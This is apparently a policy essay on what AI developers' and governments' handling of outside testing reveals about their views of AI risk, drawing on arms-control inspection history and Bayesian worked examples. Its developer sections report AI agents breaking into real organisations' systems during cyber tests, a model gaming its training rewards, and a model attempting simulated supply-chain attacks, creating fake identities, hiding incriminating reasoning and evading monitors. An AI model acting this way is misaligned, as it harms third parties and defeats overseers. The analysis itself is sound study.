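OpenAI had strong reasons to invite outside investigators whatever it believed about AI risk. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before anyone knew who was behind it, and after that an internal inquiry alone would have persuaded few people. The invitation is therefore weak evidence of concern. OpenAI's conduct during the investigation is better evidence. The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site, but when early drafts of their report showed that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them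 back twice and gave them more data. Few outsiders would have noticed if it had stopped after the first visit. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, which suggests that it used the work as well as publicising it.

OpenAI also accepted a setback unrelated to METR. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it had delayed its largest training runs while it improved its security. Delaying training sets back later products, so a company concerned about its image would usually prefer a less disruptive gesture. But OpenAI had just lost control of some of its computers, and even a company with no wider worries about AI would want to secure them before continuing.

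### Anthropic stops its tests

Anthropic responded to the same attack by checking its own test runs for similar incidents. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and within a day had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The models were working in a test environment run by Irregular, a security company. Both companies had wrongly believed that the environment was cut off from the internet.

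Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, as soon as it saw signs of a problem. It paused outside testers' work with unreleased models for several weeks. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had shut out external testers might have concluded that it was hiding bad results or no longer cared about the danger.

The rest of Anthropic's conduct makes both explanations unlikely. It briefly halted its internal tests too. It told the affected organisations what had happened, and the two it could reach had not noticed. It published the incidents on 30 July. It may have published because Irregular knew about them and silence would have been risky once OpenAI had disclosed its own breach, but that doesn't explain why it searched so many old records for bad news.

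Anthropic also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One would expect a company to stop both outside testing and this training if it thought its models might do more damage before it had better controls. A company that only wanted to get rid of embarrassing testers would have kept training. In this case, refusing testing fits concern about AI risk better than allowing it would have.

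Anthropic's explanation of the incidents became less flattering. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. At the end of August, it still blamed poor security, but it also faulted the models for reasoning their way to convenient conclusions and for being willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

In between, AISI had published an incident from its own testing. In 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so Anthropic could not blame a connection left on by mistake. The test started on 25 July, two days after Anthropic's halt. The halt did not stop AISI from using Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released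 to selected partners.

Anthropic let outside cyber testing resume on the condition that testers keep models off the internet by default, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what it may attack, and watch it continuously. Anthropic applies the same rules to itself. These rules should prevent accidents but may also prevent some discoveries, since AISI had allowed internet access to make its test more like a real attack. Anthropic allows exceptions, and how readily it grants them will show more about its motives than the rules do.

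Anthropic described some decisions it had made earlier, when no scandal was forcing it to act. In February it discarded three days of training on the first Mythos model because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Concern for its reputation can't easily explain expensive repairs that the public didn't know about. But Anthropic disclosed them in August, when it had strong reason to look careful, and it also had a commercial reason to make them, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product.

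OpenAI did not announce a halt to outside testing after the summer's test incidents. Irregular had told it of a similar problem with OpenAI models in the same kind of environment, and Irregular paused the tests itself. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that it would keep working with both AISI and Irregular and would review its rules for outside testing. Anthropic suspended external tests of unreleased models while OpenAI kept its partnerships, and a worried developer might do either. Anthropic had more reason to stop because its models had caused most of the trouble at AISI.

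### AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

AISI had already broken GPT-5.5's safeguards and reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could expect more bad news from AISI, but still gave it Astra before the release. Irregular also tested Astra, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, credits OpenAI's commitment to testing for the depth of the work. Irregular is a testing partner and has reason to be polite, but a company that wanted to punish testers for the summer's incidents would be unlikely to give Irregular such a demanding job.

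UK AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they trust) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It published this finding on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's launch announcement with its longer system card, a technical account of the model's safety. In the announcement, OpenAI presented Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. It left out independent findings that pointed the other way. The system card described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities.

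The two sets of results can both be true, because they come from different tests. Still, putting the good result in the announcement and the bad one in the technical document is what a company does when it cares about its image. If it cared only about its image, it would have tried to keep the bad result out of both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The company also pays for substantial computing power to monitor Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools.

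OpenAI went ahead with the launch anyway. On 29 September, the day after AISI's post, it added to the card a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI was evidently willing to hear bad news, publish it somewhere and spend money on safeguards, but not to withhold the product. A worried company could behave this way if it trusted the monitoring, and so could a fairly confident one that thought AISI's simulations were unrealistic.

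Whether AISI gets OpenAI's later models after publishing such a finding would normally be the most revealing evidence. It is no longer a good test, because the White House has requested that models be held back from British testers, and AISI may lose access for reasons unrelated to Astra.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine the evidence from decisions like these, as it did for the terms of access. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates for any company. Each of the four motives again starts with a 25% chance of being dominant. In this example, the developer signs a testing agreement, lets testers publish without a veto, and then keeps access open after damaging findings.

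| Chance that a developer with this motive would | Concern | Confidence | Reputation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign an agreement | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Grant publication without a veto | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Keep access open after damaging findings | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

(The chances of giving up the veto are lower for confidence and constraint than in the earlier example, because here the developer gives it up for all future reports, including those on models it has yet to build.)

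After the signature, concern's share is 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 out of a total of 0.90, or 26%. Some rows add up to 99% or 101% because of rounding.

| Dominant motive after | Concern | Confidence | Reputation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 26% | 25% | 26% | 22% |
| Granting publication | 44% | 33% | 9% | 15% |
| Keeping access open | 67% | 17% | 4% | 11% |

Signing a testing agreement barely changes how likely each motive is. Letting the testers publish makes reputation an unlikely motive but leaves concern and confidence fairly close in likelihood. Keeping access open after bad results points to concern over confidence, because a concerned developer is three times as likely as a confident one to do it.

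What the second step, granting publication, shows about motive depends on whether a rival did it first. If a rival has already given up its veto, a company that cares about its image will find it embarrassing to refuse. If the chance that a company motivated by reputation grants publication is raised from 0.1 to 0.4, the probabilities after that step become 35% for concern, 26% for confidence, 28% for reputation and 12% for constraint. If the company then keeps access open, concern rises to 59% and reputation falls to 16%.

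A public scandal has a similar effect on the third step. Under public scrutiny, a company that cares about its image might keep access open half the time instead of a fifth of the time. If the company is also following a rival's example, the final probability is 48% that its motive is concern and 32% that it is reputation. The same three decisions can therefore lead an observer to put the probability of concern at two-thirds or at just under a half, depending on the pressure on the developer.

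### Mixed motives and dependent evidence

A result of 67% for concern means that the observer puts a 67% chance on concern being the dominant motive, not that concern supplied two-thirds of the developer's motivation. The method assumes that one motive dominates, but a real company's decisions may depend on two. The observer can allow for this by adding a fifth hypothesis, that concern and reputation matter about equally, and starting all five at 20%. Suppose that a developer with this mix of motives would sign 95% of the time, allow publication 40% of the time and keep access open half the time. After all three decisions, the observer would put a 46% chance on concern alone and 31% on the mixture.

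The chance that concern is at least a large part of the motive is then 77%. Part of the increase arises because two of the five hypotheses now include concern, which gives them a combined 40% before the developer does anything. An observer who adds hypotheses should check that the way they divided the possibilities has not decided the answer.

The bad result can also change motives. OpenAI's leaders may have signed agreements in 2024 mainly for appearances and then become frightened in July 2026, when their own agents attacked their systems. Multiplying the probabilities for decisions made two years apart assumes the company had one motive throughout.

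The decisions may also depend on one another, as the terms of access sometimes do. A contract that lets testers publish freely may also require the developer to keep them for a year, which makes continued access part of the same decision. If there is a 50% chance that a contract or habit would have kept access open whatever the motive, the third row of probabilities becomes 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65. The probability that the motive was concern then rises only from 44% to 50%. If the contract made continued access certain, that probability would stay at 44%.

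The calculation should also include refusals. If a developer signs, insists on a veto and then keeps access open after bad findings, the probability that its motive is concern comes to 38%. Leaving out the veto would raise that to 48%, because insisting on one fits reputation and constraint better than concern. Counting only the generous decisions will overestimate concern in every company, since all of them have made some.

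Observers also see a biased selection of cases. They learned about GPT-5.5, the Hugging Face attack and Astra because testers, victims or the developers published what happened. Suppose ten developers each receive a damaging report in private. Five keep working with the testers, who eventually publish, while the other five let their contracts lapse and keep the reports confidential. The public record would then contain five developers that behaved well after bad results and none that behaved badly.

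## What refusing or accepting inspection showed in arms control

AI companies' reasons for admitting or refusing testers mostly remain private. Governments have argued over weapons inspectors for about a century, and archives, captured recordings and defectors have since revealed what some of those governments were thinking. Historians can therefore check what observers inferred at the time against these sources.

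Weapons inspectors try to find out whether a state is keeping a promise, such as one not to build nuclear weapons. People usually take a state's acceptance of inspection as a sign that it is keeping the promise, and refusal as a sign that it is cheating. Neither shows how dangerous the state thinks the weapon is. A government may keep every promise about a weapon it considers useless, or cheat because it considers the weapon devastating.

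An inspection decision reveals more about perceived danger when a state must admit inspectors in order to limit a rival's weapons. Let *D* be the harm the state expects from those weapons, *r* the share of it that an inspected agreement would remove, and *E* what the state would lose by exposing its own secrets. It has reason to accept if

*r × D > E*

Suppose that exposure would cost the state the equivalent of $10 billion and the agreement would remove half of the danger. Acceptance then suggests that the state puts the danger above $20 billion, while refusal fits any figure from zero to $20 billion. As with AI tests, then, acceptance is more informative when inspection exposes a lot, and refusal when it exposes little. (This assumes that the state has no other reason to accept, such as an end to sanctions.)

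### Why a state that wants limits may refuse inspectors

Rival states could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a game between two states, A and B, to explain why they seldom do. Each round, the states divide something both want, such as territory, worth 1 in total. A either offers B a share or takes a costly step that ends the game, such as going to war or building up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend *k* on new weapons. The spending produces a usable weapon with probability *λ*, and both states notice if it does. If it doesn't, A still has a chance *τ* of detecting the attempt, and inspectors raise that chance.

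Inspectors also learn things they weren't sent to find. For example, someone who checks a base for banned missiles can see how to attack the base. In the model, admitting inspectors can therefore improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

Without a deal, B arms, and A either puts up with it or fights. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes it better offers in return. If A relies on its own spies and satellites, a workable deal exists only if

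*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k*

where *δ* is how much a gain next round is worth compared with the same gain now, *S* is the total value that the deal saves, *W* is what B could expect from conflict once it had the new weapons, and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from arming in secret. The left-hand side is the most that A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that B's cheating comes to light.

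In an invented example, *δ* is 0.9, which makes the whole stream of rounds worth 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.5, succeeds 30% of the time, and would raise B's prospects in a conflict from 3 to 8. Without a deal, A would fight at once, leaving A with 5 and B with 3, so a deal preserves the other 2. The condition becomes 0.54 + 1.26*τ* ≥ 0.85, so *τ*, A's chance of catching a failed attempt, must be at least about 25%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

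Suppose that A's spies and satellites give it only a 10% chance. Inspectors would raise this to 60%, but whether they make a deal possible depends on what else they expose. (A gains in a conflict whatever B loses.)

| How A monitors B | Chance of catching B | What A could expect from conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites | 10% | 5 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Inspections that expose little | 60% | 5.5 | Deal |
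| Inspections that expose a lot | 60% | 7 | No deal, because A could exploit what it learned |

In the last row, A would attack unless the deal gave it at least 7 of the 10. That would leave B so little that it would do better to expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal would fail even if inspectors caught every violation. Coe and Vaynman call the limit on exposure the security requirement, and the tension between the two requirements the transparency-security trade-off. They find that when inspections expose nothing of military use, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

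B may therefore want the savings from a deal and still refuse inspectors. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that when there is no deal, B keeps inspectors out because letting them in would weaken it in a conflict. B isn't trying to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm.

In the model, agreement becomes easier if both governments come to think that a war would destroy more, because they then lose more when a deal collapses. Inspections that expose less also make agreement easier, so an observer can't tell from a new agreement alone whether the governments fear war more or the inspections expose less.

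### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but failed to limit armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off explains the difference. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for checking the numbers of ships, and the naval treaties provided for none.

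Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. The Allies had shown in Germany, under the Treaty of Versailles, that intrusive supervision could work. France insisted on inspections for any agreement on air or land forces because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain opposed them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. If inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines through inspections.

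Britain feared air attack but refused to let inspectors into its aircraft factories because *E* was large. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the cabinet, warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Someone who knew only about the refusal might have wrongly concluded that Britain wasn't very worried about bombers.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. The Americans called for extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. But American officials privately concluded that inspections of some production facilities would not be in their own interest either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviets would reject them and leave it the moral high ground.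 An offer to accept inspection is therefore poor evidence of willingness to be inspected when the other side is sure to refuse.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers without inspections, because satellites could by then count silos. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty needed inspectors because it abolished a class of smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Officials later realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants, and critics mocked the proposal for opening even cereal factories to inspection.

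Engineers eventually devised an X-ray sensor for the exit of one Soviet factory. It could tell a banned missile from a similar-looking permitted one without revealing how the permitted one worked. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly because inspectors would see how badly the army was run. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, complained in 1986 that inspectors would see "all that shame", but the politicians on the Politburo outvoted him.

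On this account, the Soviet Union changed its mind because it expected less harm from inspectors, not because it had become more afraid of the missiles. But greater fear is hard to rule out as a cause, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, often spoke about the danger of nuclear war. Coe and Vaynman's records show convincingly that negotiators worried about exposure, but less clearly how much this worry mattered compared with a new leader's other aims.

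### How the technology affects what a refusal means

Some weapons are easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses, from firearms to cyber weapons. It counts some of them more than once because they changed so much over time, for a total of 29 cases.

They assessed each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely a country uses the technology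 in its armed forces and economy. When integration is high, the same inspectors will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970; agreements with few obstacles | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft; agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology; some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons; almost no agreements |

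Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a dead zone. Space technology entered it in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that such a ban was impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other purposes could serve as weapons, and that inspections could reveal too much about American systems. Both governments considered an arms race in these weapons dangerous, so their failure to agree on inspections did not show that they were indifferent to the risk.

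Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses and operators keep it separate from other activities, so inspectors see little else. This is why most states have accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but it also recognised that inspections would show Moscow it was not building a bomb and so give Moscow less reason to attack. Its acceptance was therefore much stronger evidence of its fear of a Soviet attack than of its views on nuclear weapons themselves.

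The four groups are uneven in size, and two cases can't establish much about a whole category. Vaynman and Volpe also judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They partly disagree with the earlier study about SALT I, which they attribute less to better satellites than to military missiles having moved into silos and no longer looking like space-launch rockets. But neither explanation requires the superpowers to have become more afraid of missiles between 1964 and 1972.

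Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only deep in their software, and armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes that governments will hesitate to show it to anyone. They suggest that agreements limiting how states use AI might work better than agreements limiting which systems they own. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a government's refusal to open its AI systems to a rival is weak evidence that it thinks AI is safe.

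### South Africa after it dismantled its bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had them dismantled, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors began checking its nuclear material later that year, but the government did not admit that it had built bombs. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993 and invited the inspectors to examine the former weapons programme, including its military sites.

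De Klerk gave strategic reasons for dismantling South Africa's nuclear bombs. He said the country no longer needed a deterrent because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia had become independent and the Cold War was over, and that the bombs had become an obstacle to normal relations with other countries. Some critics suspected that the white government did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs.

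The inspectors visited the sites, interviewed people who had worked there and found no sign that any of the programme survived. Accepting inspection was good evidence of compliance, because a government that had kept a bomb would have taken a serious risk by letting inspectors choose where to look. But the openness had limits, because officials had destroyed many of the programme's records before the announcement.

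The invitation was much weaker evidence that South Africa's leaders thought nuclear weapons too dangerous to exist. De Klerk's stated reasons and his critics' suspicions both explain it without that belief. By 1993 inspectors could expose little that South Africa still needed to protect, so *E* was low and accepting inspection could not show much about *D*. The decision to give up six working bombs was stronger evidence, but a government that simply no longer needed them could have made the same decision.

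### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material throughout the 1980s, and said its programme was peaceful. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium for a bomb. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the inspections "utterly failed" to uncover a weapons programme that cost billions of dollars. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

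Accepting these inspections required little of Iraq. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and in practice did not search for undeclared sites. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex they visited regularly. Treaty membership also helped Iraq present itself as a legitimate customer for nuclear equipment. A state with a secret programme had as much reason to accept inspections as a state without one, and perhaps more, since it needed the cover.

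Iraq's acceptance of inspection was poor evidence of compliance, so it could hardly show what Saddam thought about nuclear weapons. He wanted them because he thought they would make Iraq much more powerful. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors ask about and visit more places. A state that accepts it gives better evidence of compliance than Iraq ever did.

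### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association explains that Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare everything and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary before the Council would lift sanctions. Iraq repeatedly delayed inspectors or kept them out of particular buildings. It said it had disarmed and that some inspectors were spies.

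The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how American analysts came to assume that Iraq was always deceptive, and that it was deceptive because it had weapons to hide. They had reasons to think so, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, and inspectors learned about it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Time similarly summarised a CIA review of the intelligence failure, saying that the agency believed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about them before.

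Charles Duelfer, who led the final American search for weapons in Iraq, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war (Arms Control Today, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). However, Iraq hoped to resume the work once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life. The United States was helping his opponents plan coups, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted to question members of the Special Security Organisation, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also protected him. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved sites like these, and on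 captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger to the regime. Coe and Vaynman see no support for the common theory that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

Fear of a coup probably explains only part of Iraq's obstruction. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) points out that Iraq's leaders could not get sanctions lifted either by admitting more about past programmes or by continuing to deny them. They also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their policy, so some of the obstruction was not Saddam's decision.

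CIA analysts overestimated how strongly Iraq's obstruction of inspectors indicated that it was armed. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time and a disarmed Iraq would do so 10% of the time. Obstruction should then raise an observer's confidence that Iraq was armed from 50% to 90%. But if a disarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 80% of the time because Saddam feared assassination, confidence should rise only to 54%. Few American officials understood how much Saddam feared the inspections, so most had no reason to assume the higher rate. The CIA faulted its analysts for failing to see events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive, which obtained the agency's review.

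Saddam may also have misjudged what the United States knew. The Foreign Service Journal reports that he knew the state of his own programmes and felt that the United States must know it too. If so, he would not have expected anyone to infer much from a refusal to be inspected.

Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, when an American invasion was becoming likely. This was better evidence about whether Iraq had banned weapons than its earlier obstruction, because inspectors now had a good chance of finding any large stockpile. Duelfer later called the decision to let them in a "key indicator" that Iraq had no such stockpile, according to PBS (2004). But by then many officials saw even cooperation as deceit. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to nerve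 agents. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations as proof of concealment, but the Pentagon later found that Iraq had been trying to comply.

Coe and Vaynman think that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the United States would not have invaded. Whether they are right depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration acted mainly to remove the threat from Iraq's supposed weapons and links to terrorists. The other holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

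According to Duelfer's report, Saddam believed that such weapons had helped Iraq win its war with Iran in the 1980s. He thought them powerful throughout, but he accepted inspections in the 1980s and obstructed them in the 1990s, after changes in how much inspectors could see and who might use what they saw.

### The United States and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft. He said it would not help anyone detect cheating and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

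At the same time, the Bush administration said it was very worried about biological weapons. In November it accused Iraq, North Korea and other states of developing them, and proposed other measures, such as national criminal laws and investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Critics found this hard to reconcile with its refusal of inspections. The administration also disliked several other international agreements, so its technical objections may have been partly a pretext.

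In terms of the earlier inequality, Mahley was claiming that *r* was low and *E* was high. Biotechnology is one of the five cases in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, which supports both claims. A laboratory can make a vaccine and a weapon with much the same equipment, and the American drug industry had many valuable secrets that a visitor could notice.

The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts, and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials said the work was for defence, but some arms control experts thought it came close to breaking the convention. Inspectors might have exposed these projects to other states or started an embarrassing argument about whether they were legal. Coe and Vaynman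 cite a history of the Soviet programme according to which the United States had already passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

The secret projects suggest that American officials took biological weapons seriously, since governments seldom study defences against a threat they dismiss. Spending on civilian biodefence then rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year by the mid-2000s. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001, so the increase may partly reflect those attacks rather than what officials had believed in July. Still, the increase makes it hard to argue that the United States refused inspection because it thought the danger was small.

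The United States accepted inspections for chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but refused them for biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical weapons had few military uses, although the civilian industry was large, and that companies had pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The American government had little reason to consider nerve gas more dangerous than smallpox, so what inspectors would have learned explains its decisions better than how much it feared each weapon.

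### What made a decision informative

South Africa's invitation to inspectors was better evidence of compliance than Iraq's acceptance of inspections in the 1980s because inspectors in South Africa had much more say in where they went. When inspectors are unlikely to find an existing violation, states that are cheating accept inspection as well as states that are complying, so an observer should ask how likely the inspectors were to find a violation if there was one.

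Refusals were hardest to interpret when inspectors would have seen something else the government wanted to hide. Britain had its empty stores to hide, Saddam his bodyguards and America its biodefence laboratories. Each government had a strong reason to refuse, whether or not it was complying and however much it feared the weapon. A refusal would have been more damning if inspectors could have answered one narrow question and learned nothing else. Once engineers had built the X-ray sensor for the INF Treaty, a government that rejected it could not easily have cited the risk of exposing its other missiles.

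The pattern of a refusal can also reveal its motive. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected with Saddam's safety. Analysts could have noticed this at the time, and it should have made them consider that Iraq might be protecting Saddam rather than hiding weapons. It would not have proved that Iraq was disarmed, because the same organisation had guarded both Saddam and the weapons.

The evidence that states thought a weapon was dangerous came mostly from conduct other than accepting or refusing inspection. The United States spent heavily on defences against biological weapons while refusing inspection, and Baldwin warned about bombers while his government wanted no inspectors. Accepting inspection could show fear of a weapon only when a state exposed something valuable in return for limits on its rival. The INF Treaty comes closest to this among the agreements described here,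 because both superpowers let the other's inspectors into sensitive sites to remove missiles that could reach their cities or their allies' within minutes. Even then, negotiators spent years reducing what the inspectors would see, and each reduction lowered the amount of fear either side needed to sign.

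## What governments' handling of AI testing shows about their beliefs

People often treat three government practices in AI testing as one: testing models made by domestic companies, sharing the results with the public or allies, and letting outsiders inspect what the government and its companies are doing. A government may be eager to test models but still keep the results private and refuse outside inspection.

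Testing domestic companies' models gives a government information without exposing any of its own secrets. Officials who think AI's capabilities matter therefore have reason to test, whether they see those capabilities as a danger, an opportunity or both. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network shows defenders what to repair and intelligence agencies what they could use. Sharing is riskier because the results may help attackers, embarrass a company or inform a rival, and letting a rival inspect can expose much more. By November 2026 the United States, Britain, the European Union and China all had some way to examine commercial models, but none had announced that it would let a rival power inspect its own AI work.

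### Secrecy about American tests

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the new executive order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. The halt is well established, since Congress asked about it in August and the Associated Press found in November that the centre still wasn't publishing. It is less certain who ordered it. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials.

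Cairncross's office also refused to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports the refusal, citing the office's letter.

Then the centre's staff moved closer to the White House. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House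 office. The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is.

### Worry, control or politics

Officials who take AI's capabilities seriously might want all of this. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose which model to use, and a published threshold for testing could help a developer stay just below it. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluations, and the Journal's sources saw the executive order as a win for the two men.

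Britain's AISI, however, published findings about the same companies' models, including how long its experts took to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. So either the two governments disagree about how much such reports help attackers, or the Americans had other reasons for not publishing. We would also expect a worried government to fund its testers well and give them a leader, but CAISI's budget was small, and the head of its parent institute was filling in as director. But some of the serious work may have moved to the security agencies, whose spending on it is not public.

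A wish for control explains the pattern better. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same month named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out. But a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre about two months before the order, so Cairncross may not have forced his way in.

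Politics explains some of the personnel decisions. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier, to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the centre might now soften its findings to please the industry. OpenAI's request that the government strengthen CAISI seems at odds with that fear, but OpenAI might prefer civilian testers it knows to security officials who could delay its products.

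The halt on publication, the refusal of documents and the request to hold models back from AISI all trace to Cairncross's office, and the change in reporting lines also favoured that office. An observer shouldn't count these as four separate pieces of evidence. If each act is twice as likely when the administration mainly wants control as when it doesn't, four independent acts would raise the probability that it does from 50% to 94%. But if all four follow from one office's general preference for secrecy, they would raise it only to about 67%. They may also be better evidence about an office whose job is cybersecurity than about the president.

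The most reasonable conclusion is that influential officials think advanced models matter to national security and want to decide who learns about them. This suggests they believe AI is powerful, but it is little evidence that they fear losing control of it, since they would also guard a weapon they expected to work perfectly.

### Britain and the European Union

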